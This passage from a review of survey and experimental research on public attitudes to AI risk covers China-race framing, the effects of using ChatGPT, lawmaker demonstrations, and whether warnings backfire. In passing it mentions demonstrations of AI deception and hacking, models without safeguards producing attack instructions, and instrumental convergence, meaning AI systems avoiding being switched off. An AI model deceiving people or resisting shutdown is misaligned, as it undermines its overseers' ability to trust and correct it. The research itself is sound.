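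The chapter also says that readers of the Musk article were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives, but the evidence for this is thin. The Center for the Governance of AI's appendix gives the correlation between the two answers as −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference that small. Across the whole sample the two answers were almost unrelated, so many Americans evidently saw no contradiction in wanting both to outspend China and to cooperate with it.

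Nobody seems to have published an experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave randomly chosen people a "beat China" message and then measured their support for safety rules or a treaty. Many polls, however, have asked about American leadership in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), which used a verbal scale, 43% called it extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats giving those answers.

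When poll questions set leadership in AI against safety, respondents tend to choose safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, although a majority also wanted to keep the American lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar preference in a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations.

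These polls are good evidence that the race argument does not automatically defeat safety rules, but poor evidence of how much support it takes away. A forced-choice question states the argument in a few words after "even if", which is much less exposure than a television advertisement that shows Chinese missiles, names a senator and runs for a month. The polls also have no comparison group that answers the same question without the mention of China, so we can't tell how much even those few words reduced support. For example, if 75% wanted stricter rules without the mention of China and 60% wanted them with it, a majority would still favor safety, but the race argument would have reduced support by 15 percentage points.

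Cheng (2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which messages about foreign threats made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In a companion study, he varied whether people heard that the same AI model came from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. He concludes that people judge AI partly by its national identity. But people who dislike a rival's AI may still want strict rules for their own country's AI.

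The combined effect of a warning and the race argument is hard to predict. Sceptics say that the warning exaggerates the danger of AI, so their argument and the warning push the same belief in opposite directions. A supporter of the race can accept the whole warning and reply that China must not be the first to have something so powerful. A more frightening warning could then make the race argument *more* persuasive, and a campaign that got +6 from its warning alone might end up below zero once its opponents mentioned China. Or people who fear a catastrophe may stop caring who wins, which seems to have been the aim of Musk's article about war.

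The effect of the race argument may depend on the policy it is used against. It is much stronger against a law that binds only American companies than against a treaty that also binds China. This may be why the conservative men in Engagious's groups who worried about China mostly favoured such a treaty.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* offers some support for this from seven countries. In its conjoint experiment, people chose between hypothetical rules for AI whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected their choices. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation. The preference for international regulation was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI, where one might expect talk of a race to reduce support the most. But respondents did not first hear the argument that the other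 side would cheat, which is probably the objection a treaty campaign would face most often.

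## What seeing or using AI does to risk attitudes

Arguments and rebuttals describe AI, but people also judge it from experience. Someone might hear that AI writes good business emails, watch a colleague write one with a chatbot, use a chatbot to write one themselves, or be rejected for a job because software ranked their application low. Any of these could make that person more or less worried about AI.

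| Contact with AI | Why concern might rise | Why concern might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing what it can do | A vague danger becomes specific | The claim sounds like hype |
| Watching it | The viewer has evidence that the ability exists | The AI makes mistakes, or the demonstration looks staged |
| Using it | It does part of the user's own job | It becomes familiar and useful, and its mistakes become obvious |
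| Receiving its decisions | It can cost someone money or work, with nobody to argue with | The decisions seem fair, or turn out well |

The effect of seeing AI make mistakes is especially hard to predict, because a chatbot that invents a court case looks too weak to threaten humanity but also too unreliable to run a hospital. People can also notice errors without changing their general view. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people got warnings about risks while they used chatbots. They came to see the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change.

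Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can't show how using it affects attitudes. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* surveyed the same people in Denmark in 2022 and 2024, and found that ChatGPT users were more likely than non-users to move from being undecided to seeing benefits from AI in health care. Using ChatGPT may have persuaded them, or they may have tried it because they were already becoming more positive about AI.

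### Using ChatGPT for work tasks

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, avoided this problem by assigning ChatGPT use at random. Between 19 and 28 July 2023, they gave three tasks to 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved a harsh, misspelt email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts on a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

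| Answer | Without ChatGPT | Effect of using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is likely to replace my job within five years | 19% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job because others have better technological skills | 9% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 |
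| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 |

Using ChatGPT for a few short tasks made people less worried about AI in general, without making them more worried about their own jobs. This is most likely because they found it useful, as the vast majority of users said they did. The tasks also would not have shown them a dangerous side of AI, since having a chatbot tidy up an email gives people little reason to think about systems that act on their own.

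The control group also had ChatGPT accounts, so the experiment measured the effect of some additional use rather than first use. But 23% of participants said they never used their accounts and only 30% used ChatGPT every week, so most had little experience with it.

Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues, in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change. In another experiment, with 314 people, stories in which AI took control away from humans made readers more anxious about losing their jobs to AI.

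### Why people who felt safe wanted more protection

The participants who used ChatGPT also became more favourable to government help for workers. On a five-point scale, support for government training rose by 0.21 points. Support for guaranteed jobs rose by 0.14 and for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed by 0.13, though both results fell just short of statistical significance. They also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10.

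This is a puzzle for what political economists call the risk-insurance theory. On this theory, people support social policy because new technology makes them think they could lose their jobs, and they want the state to insure them against that. A worker who sees a 20% chance of unemployment should therefore value benefits more than one who sees a 2% chance. Using ChatGPT didn't increase people's sense of personal risk, so the theory predicts that it shouldn't have increased their demand for protection. If anything, people who now expected to gain from AI should have been less willing to pay for a safety net.

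Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about others, a motive they call sociotropic. Someone who finds that ChatGPT speeds up their own work may conclude that they will be fine but that less adaptable colleagues won't be. The researchers didn't preregister this explanation, and they list no question about how many other people would lose their jobs. The written answers at the end of the survey also fit the explanation poorly, because people who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and the need for help, and slightly more about AI's limitations.

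The risk-insurance theory fits the results better among people without a university degree. In that group, using ChatGPT raised the share who feared losing their job to someone with better skills from 6% to 14%, and raised support for guaranteed jobs by 0.45 points. Among graduates, the share with that fear fell from 11% to 8%, though the change wasn't significant, and support for guaranteed jobs hardly changed. But graduates' support for training rose by 0.19 points, which personal risk doesn't explain. The results for people without degrees are uncertain because there were only 213 of them.

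Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT's answers made people more favourable to social policy in general. In one task, the treatment group used ChatGPT to help judge the arguments for and against a universal basic income, and its answers may have been sympathetic to the case for one. The researchers could test this by replacing that task with one about, say, school uniforms.

In the abstract of the journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) claimed only that using AI strengthened support for "activating" policies, which help people find or keep work. That fits the evidence better, because the clearest increase was in support for training.

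The finding about personal risk may not hold for today's AI. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers expect that perceived risk could rise as companies use AI more widely. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of American workers concerned about losing their job to AI grew in 2025. Gallup found in 2026 that frequent use did not ease this fear. In another American survey, conducted into the first half of 2026, fear rose with weekly hours of use and was greatest among people who used AI for core parts of their job, such as programming, rather than just to draft text. Programmers may both use AI more and have more reason to fear it, so these surveys can't show that use causes fear. They do suggest that the kind of use matters. An experiment in which an AI agent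 did most of a participant's real job might produce very different results from one about emails.

### Working for an algorithm

People have less choice about AI when an employer or a government uses it to make decisions about them. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv studied this in a field experiment, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023 they began recruiting American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers answered one survey before their job, another straight after it, and a third, which seemed to come from a different employer, four to seven days later. About 1,500 completed the third.

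Margalit and Raviv randomised three things:

1. Workers learned that either an algorithm or a human member of staff had assigned their task.
2. They received either the task they wanted, which paid $3, or a less attractive one, which paid $1.
3. The task involved reading expert comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion.

All participants did the same work, whatever the task was called. The experiment measured their support for using algorithms instead of people in public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and how to allocate food stamps.

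Working for an algorithm didn't change that support, even among workers who had lost the better-paid task because of it. The largest estimate of its effect was 0.010 points on the study's combined scale, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.005 to 0.025. Reading positive comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 points, so the experiment could probably have detected an effect that large from working for an algorithm.

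People the algorithm had supposedly chosen were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. They noticed the algorithm and disliked it, but they didn't conclude that the government shouldn't use one. Perhaps they minded being rejected more than they minded the algorithm. Some complained that the algorithm didn't know them, while others said the same about "Danielle", the human who had turned them down.

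The positive comments about AI raised support by 12 percentage points for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and the negative comments lowered it by 8 points. The comments had little effect on support for using algorithms in decisions about parole and restraining orders, which people already opposed most.

The experience was mild, though. Workers read that an algorithm had made one decision, which cost them at most $2, and never saw it working. Someone who loses a visa or a disability payment because of an algorithm's decision has much more reason to think about how governments use algorithms. The survey also covered many decisions unrelated to hiring, and it had no question about how dangerous AI is.

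In *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues similarly found that talking to a chatbot changed people's attitudes to that chatbot but not to AI in general. In April 2023 they randomly assigned 220 people to have a short conversation with a chatbot or not, then asked about that chatbot and about AI in medicine, recruitment and government. With about 110 people per group, an effect had to be nearly 0.4 SD for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed smaller changes in general attitudes.

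### Demonstrations for lawmakers and the public

Campaigners, companies and officials have held many demonstrations of what AI can do, often for politicians. Researchers from 14 universities showed congressional staff AI tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 government researchers showed Congress that AI models without safeguards could produce instructions for bombs and cyberattacks.

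The Center for AI Policy said it was "confident" that its exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but it offered no measurement of any effect. Some exhibitors also combine evidence with advocacy. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, demonstrated AI deception and recommended compulsory safety audits. The founders of the non-profit CivAI show state lawmakers deepfakes and other AI abilities without proposing specific policies, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. CivAI's approach would make it easier to tell whether the demonstration itself changed anyone's mind.

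No published randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people an AI agent hacking a network or deceiving its testers and then compared their views of AI risk with those of an untreated group. Two planned studies come closer than most, but both concern work and the economy rather than catastrophe, and neither has published results. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger) describes an experiment in the United States and Germany with videos of expert forecasts and of simulated encounters with AI as a coworker or competitor. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial with videos that explain how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and an unrelated economics video for the control group.

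Deepfakes would be a poor choice for a first experiment because so many people already worry about them. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey from mid-2024, 90% were concerned. But a scale with finer degrees of concern leaves more room to measure an increase. In the American survey *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), almost 40% were "extremely concerned" that faked photos and audio could manipulate an election, so about 60% could still have reported more concern.

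Seeing something does not always have more effect than reading about it. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with written versions, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. A recording of a real cyberattack might have more effect than a generated video, because it is evidence as well as illustration.

But such a recording proves less than it seems to. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes what an AI model can do from whether it behaves as its developers intended. A model that writes malware when a researcher asks for it has shown only that it can. One successful attack also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, since presenters can choose the run that worked. According to Citizen Portal, when Anthropic showed lawmakers a video of a simulated cyberattack, its representative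 said in answer to questions that the video was sped up and that the tools had taken substantial effort to develop. Viewers who can't ask such questions could overestimate the danger.

### When a demonstration both impresses and frightens people

Suppose people watch an AI agent find a flaw in a hospital's computer system and break in within minutes. They may decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, because criminals could use it, and also more valuable, because the hospital could use it to find the flaw first. On scales from 1 to 10, their average rating of AI's danger might rise from 5 to 7 and their average rating of its benefits from 6 to 8. A researcher who asked only whether the benefits outweigh the risks might find no change.

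Researchers need to measure perceived danger and benefit separately, as *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) does. They should also question the same people before and after they see or use AI. Otherwise, if both averages rise, researchers can't tell whether everyone became more impressed and more frightened, or whether half saw only the benefit and the other half only the danger.

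These two audiences might want different policies. People who see more of both benefits and risks might want safety tests and licences but oppose a ban, since a ban would give up the benefits. A divided audience might split between a ban and no rules at all. The British ChatGPT experiment suggests that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still want government to do more, although its participants wanted more training and fewer limits on the technology.

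A good trial could randomly assign people to five groups:

- a video of the same length about something unrelated
- a written account of an AI agent breaking into a test network
- an unedited recording of that break-in
- a session in which participants direct the agent themselves in a sealed test network
- a recording of the same agent finding and repairing the flaw.

Researchers could measure the effect of watching by comparing the recording with the written account, and the effect of taking part by comparing the session with the recording. The repair video would show whether people fear the ability itself or how someone uses it. With 400 people in each group (2,000 in total), researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups. They could also tell a random half of those who saw the break-in how often the agent failed.

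Officials are harder to study because there are so few of them. If 200 congressional offices agreed to take part, organisers could randomly assign 100 to see the demonstration this week and 100 to see it next month, then survey all of them in between. Every office would still see the demonstration, but the survey would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, or a little under 0.3 SD if the offices had also answered the questions beforehand and their answers were fairly stable.

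## Who changes their mind: the unconcerned, the already worried and the experts

Campaigners want to know whose minds a warning changes. Trippenbach and colleagues, for instance, identify two segments of the public as particularly receptive. But three things can make someone unlikely to be persuaded by a warning, and researchers often conflate them. People with low concern think the danger is small, people with low familiarity haven't heard the arguments, and opponents reject the message's conclusion, whether that is a claim about danger or a proposal for a law.

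A nurse who has never considered whether AI could cause human extinction has low familiarity, but she might still put the probability at 30% in a survey. An engineer who has read the arguments and puts it at 0.1% has low concern and high familiarity. An investor who puts it at 20% but opposes every proposed rule because he wants to beat China is a worried opponent.

The nurse would learn something new from a talk that explains the basic case for AI risk. The engineer has heard that case before and would need an answer to his objections, while the investor already accepts the danger and would need an argument about policy. A researcher who grouped these people only by their estimates of the risk would put the nurse and the investor in the same group.

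### Newcomers and experts in one audience

About 180 people came to Kestin and Soares's event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and 89 of them answered a survey both before and after it. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose by about 6 points. The second survey also asked how much people had heard about such arguments before that day.

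| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all and moved up.

The share of people who moved up falls steadily with familiarity, but the size of their increases doesn't. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its band, so one step in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. The nine newcomers who moved up rose by about 20 points each. The twelve people in the moderate group who moved up must have risen by roughly 25 points or more each for the whole group to average +10.

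"Expert level" describes how well people thought they knew the arguments, not whether they were AI researchers. The fall in this group comes from two people who dropped about 20 points each. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to Kestin's counterargument that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but if experts were equally likely to move up or down, any two who moved would both go down a quarter of the time.

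Familiarity predicted who changed their estimates, but initial estimates did not. The familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers changed theirs more. With only 89 people, though, the study could easily have missed a weak link between initial estimates and how much people changed them.

Newcomers and people who had already heard a lot about the subject started with similar estimates, which is puzzling. If arguments about extinction raise people's estimates and the increase lasts, the newcomers should have started lower. One possible explanation is that few newcomers go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless they are already worried. Others are that people who read more also come across counterarguments, or that the first shock fades. After the event, people less familiar with the subject tended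 to give higher estimates than those more familiar with it, so some newcomers may have moved further than they would after a year of reading.

The timing of the familiarity question is also a problem, because someone whose estimate has just jumped by 20 points may conclude that they knew very little beforehand. Low familiarity would then look like the cause of the jump when it was partly a result. There were also 40 people who answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second, the results from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive the event was.

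People's confidence in their estimates rose too, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among the newcomers. Those whose estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but someone who wanted to please the speaker could have raised both answers.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. The survey was anonymous and its two main questions came from earlier work by others, which limits how much that interest could have affected the answers. It would still be useful for someone without a stake to repeat the study and have half of the audience answer the second survey before the talk instead of after it.

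The event also can't show how opponents react, because only about six of the 89 people didn't already agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

### AI researchers who read a warning

AI researchers include many more sceptics. For his 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

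Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The three warnings were an excerpt from Russell about AI systems with the wrong goals, an essay by Joy mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Aschenbrenner. The control, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, didn't mention extinction.

After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned. Neither change was distinguishable from chance, and reactions to the four texts didn't differ significantly. Field thinks people may have resisted changing their minds because their beliefs form coherent worldviews, in which each belief supports the others. One group of experts sees AI as a controllable tool, and another sees it as a potentially uncontrollable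 agent.

His sample was too small to show that experts resist arguments. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a difference between two texts had to be about 0.8 SD for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or perhaps 0.6 SD after adjusting for participants' earlier answers. The study would usually have missed an effect like the one Hoes and Gilardi found among the public, which was probably a little over 0.2 SD.

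Field also asked participants how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. He found that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23).

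The differences were larger on some questions. Another of the terms was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, campaigners would have an easier task, because explaining an idea is easier than winning an argument. But worried people also have more reason to look these ideas up, and AI safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, learn the vocabulary at work. These researchers' average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew "instrumental convergence" about two standard deviations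 better than everyone else, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.24 between knowing the term and agreeing that risks are overstated, even if familiarity were unrelated to concern among the other 91%.

The Harvard audience also counts against a simple link between familiarity and worry, since people there who had heard a great deal about AI risk started out no more worried than newcomers. Field could test his explanation more directly by explaining instrumental convergence clearly to a larger group of researchers and checking whether this has more effect on those who didn't know the idea.

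### Five points near zero and five points in the middle

Whether the unconcerned or the worried change more can depend on how researchers measure change. Suppose a warning raises one person's estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 10% and another's from 50% to 55%. Both estimates rose by five percentage points, but the first doubled while the second grew by a tenth.

Statisticians often compare such changes in log-odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

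| Change in estimate | Change in odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.053 to 0.111 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 1.00 to 1.22 | 0.20 |

On this scale the first person moved almost four times as far.

Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how strongly someone treated the message as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Evidence that moves one person from 5% to 10% should move another from 50% to 68%. A person who moves only from 50% to 55% has given it much less weight. Percentage points are better for comparing expected harm, because a five-point increase represents the same number of expected deaths whatever the starting probability.

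The choice of scale probably doesn't explain the pattern at Harvard, because the groups with different levels of familiarity started at about the same level. The choice matters much more when researchers compare sceptics with worried people, whose estimates are far apart by definition.

### How ceilings and chance imitate a difference

The upper limit of a scale can also make worried people seem harder to persuade. At Harvard, someone who started in the 80–95% band could rise by only 10 points, while someone who started in the 40–60% band could rise by almost 50. On the question about making extinction risk a global priority, 73% had already chosen "strongly agree", so no argument could have raised their answers.

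Regression to the mean is harder to spot. A person's answer depends partly on a stable opinion and partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a misread question. When an answer is unusually low or high, chance is often part of the reason, so the same person's next answer tends to be closer to the average.

Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 1 to 10, the average is 5, and 36% of the variation in answers is chance. Those who first answered 2 would then average about 3.1 when asked again, even if they had seen nothing in between. Now suppose a warning raises each person's concern by 0.5 points.

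| First answer | Second answer, no warning | Second answer, after the warning | Apparent change | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 7.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

A researcher without a control group would conclude that the warning persuaded the unconcerned and backfired among the worried. A control group would let the researcher compare treated and untreated people who gave the same first answer, and the effect would be 0.5 among both the unconcerned and the worried. Regression to the mean is a danger mainly when researchers group people by their first answer to a question they later repeat, so Kestin and Soares mostly avoided it by grouping people by familiarity.

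### What counts as backlash

People often say that a message "backfired" when an audience disliked it or ignored it. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, use a stricter definition. For a message that argues for greater concern, the effect on one person is

effect = concern after seeing the message − concern the same person would have had without it.

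Backlash means that this number is below zero after a warning, or above zero after a reassuring message. A listener who responds to a warning by calling the speaker a fool but becomes slightly more worried hasn't shown backlash.

Nobody can observe a message's effect on one person, because the same person can't both see and not see it, so researchers can only compare group averages. If sceptics who read a warning are less worried on average than sceptics who didn't, at least some of the readers must have reacted against it. But a positive average effect doesn't prove that nobody did. If a warning raises concern by one point for 90 people and lowers it by two points for another 10, the average effect is +0.7 points.

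### Political arguments mostly move both sides the same way

The idea that contrary evidence hardens opinions owes much to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters and opponents both said they had come to hold their original views more strongly. But the experiment had no comparison group, because every student saw mixed evidence, and it relied on the students' own judgments of how their views had changed.

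Guess and Coppock ran a revised version of the experiment with 686 people, a count corrected in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They randomly assigned participants to read pairs of invented research reports, each finding that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect. The table shows how much higher people's answers were, on scales from 1 to 7, after two reports that it reduced crime than after two that it increased crime.

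| Answer | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty reduces crime | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Support for the death penalty | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Neither supporters nor opponents of the policy moved against the evidence, and both groups changed their belief about crime by the same amount. Supporters changed their view of the policy more, perhaps partly because opponents' average was already below 2 on that scale and had little room to fall.

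In another of their experiments, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Those who saw two in favour of raising it named a higher ideal wage than those who saw one on each side. The difference was $1.40 among people who already wanted a high minimum wage and $0.60 among those who wanted a low one, though the $0.60 difference wasn't statistically significant.

The last experiment took place in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when backlash should have been likely. Evidence against gun control still reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who already favoured them. It had little effect on opponents, and views on specific gun policies barely changed in either group.

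Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 effects on supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information, and the exception was close to zero. The 24 results aren't independent, because the same people answered more than one question, but if backlash were common, there should have been more exceptions.

Coppock (2021) calls this pattern "parallel" persuasion in a draft of his 2022 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*. Groups that start far apart move in the same direction by about the same amount, so they end up about as far apart as before. The minimum wage and death penalty results support the claim about direction better than the claim about size. Coppock also points out that a survey can record different effects in two groups even when the underlying effects are equal. A ceiling on the response scale can cause this.

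Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, reached a similar result with factual corrections. An earlier study had found that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no such backfire on any of them.

Guess and Coppock cite two exceptions. In one study, some climate messages had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. In another, correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. Guess and Coppock also speculate that backlash may be more common in arguments where the two sides insult each other than in a survey that presents evidence calmly.

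Parallel persuasion also applies only to reasons and evidence. Cues about which party supports a policy can push the two parties' supporters apart, so a debate that begins with arguments about AI safety could divide people by party once each party has a known position.

### Has a warning about AI ever backfired?

No published experiment appears to show that a warning about AI risk reduced concern among supporters of one party or people who were already sceptical. The results that look most like backlash have simpler explanations.

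In the main round of AI Impacts' poll, 15% of participants lowered their estimate of the risk after reading an argument. No group answered twice without reading anything, so we can't tell how many would have lowered their estimate anyway. People may think more carefully the second time or forget their first number. The two Harvard experts who lowered their estimates may also have done so for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

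Engagious reported that company leaders' warnings convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives, a difference that could occur without any backlash. Roniger's experiment is better evidence on backlash because it had a control group, and her fear article made people less likely to call the risk "extremely low". A few sceptics could still have become more dismissive while a larger number became more worried.

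*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested another kind of warning about AI. Researchers warned some people that ChatGPT was politically biased, then measured how well it could talk them out of a misconception about economics. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). This is weak evidence that the parties respond alike, and it concerns trust in a chatbot's claims rather than fear of what AI might do.

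Backlash may be less likely on AI than on guns or abortion. Battiston and colleagues note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, so fewer people have a party position to defend. Some people are still committed sceptics, but a sample of the general public contains too few of them to test well for backlash. If 10% of the public are committed sceptics, a survey of 2,000 people would include about 200, with 100 in each group. That is enough to reliably detect a backlash of about 0.4 SD but not one of 0.1 SD, which would need about 1,600 sceptics in each group.

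Screening participants first would make experiments on sceptics cheaper. Guess and Coppock surveyed 1,659 people about the death penalty, then invited only the 933 with clear and consistent views to the main experiment. Researchers could ask people a short question about extinction from AI, invite the sceptics back a week later and randomly assign half of them to read a warning.

Researchers testing whether warnings backfire can't rely only on estimates of the chance of extinction, because people who already say zero can't go any lower. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, 13% of Americans gave that answer. Researchers could also ask whether AI companies should develop the technology faster, since even people who answered zero could support that more strongly after reading a warning they disliked.

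## Why greater concern does not always change policy support

Many campaigners warn the public about AI because they want governments to act. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A warning makes people more concerned about AI.
2. People who are more concerned about AI support regulation more.
3. So the warning makes people support regulation more.

A warning can make people more worried about AI without increasing their support for regulation, even if worried people support regulation more than others do. That pattern comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't establish what happens when the same person becomes more worried. Suppose people who distrust large companies tend to think AI is dangerous and also tend to want the government to control it. A survey would then show more support for regulation among worried people. But a warning can make someone worry about AI without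 making them distrust companies, and their view of regulation may stay the same.

Policy preferences can also affect how concerned people are. Someone who already wants the government to restrict technology companies may find it easier to believe that their products are dangerous.

### How closely concern and policy support go together

In surveys, concern about AI is strongly linked to support for restricting it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measured perceived risk in mid-2023 with four statements, including "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and one saying that AI may harm future generations. Respondents whose perceived risk was one standard deviation (SD) higher were 0.49 SD more supportive of slowing AI development and 0.59 SD more supportive of bans on advanced AI. These figures adjust for age, politics, trust and several other traits.

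The adjustment can only remove the influence of traits that the survey measured. People also answered the risk and policy questions in a single sitting and on the same scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which makes any two such answers look more closely related than they are. The paper says that its data can't establish causation.

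A more recent survey suggests that support for regulation doesn't rise steadily with concern about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, people who saw AI mainly as a risk agreed that it "requires regulation" 0.63 points more than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. But people in the middle agreed 0.21 points less than those who saw an opportunity. People with a clear view of AI in either direction may have thought more about rules for it, or some respondents may choose the middle of every scale.

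To predict how a warning will affect policy support, we need to know how much support changes when concern changes. Suppose that people with 1 SD more concern show 0.5 SD more support, but 0.2 SD of that difference comes from traits such as distrust of companies, which the warning doesn't affect. Raising concern by 1 SD would then raise support by 0.3 SD. A warning that raises concern by 0.2 SD, about the effect that five headlines seem to have had in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, would raise support by only 0.06 SD. If half the public supported a law beforehand, about 52% would support it afterwards.

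### Forecasts that AI will soon take jobs

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more government action when they hear that AI will soon take jobs. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts described experts who thought AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would do their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry and gave their views on several policies.

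UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a timeline, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no effect on policy preferences.

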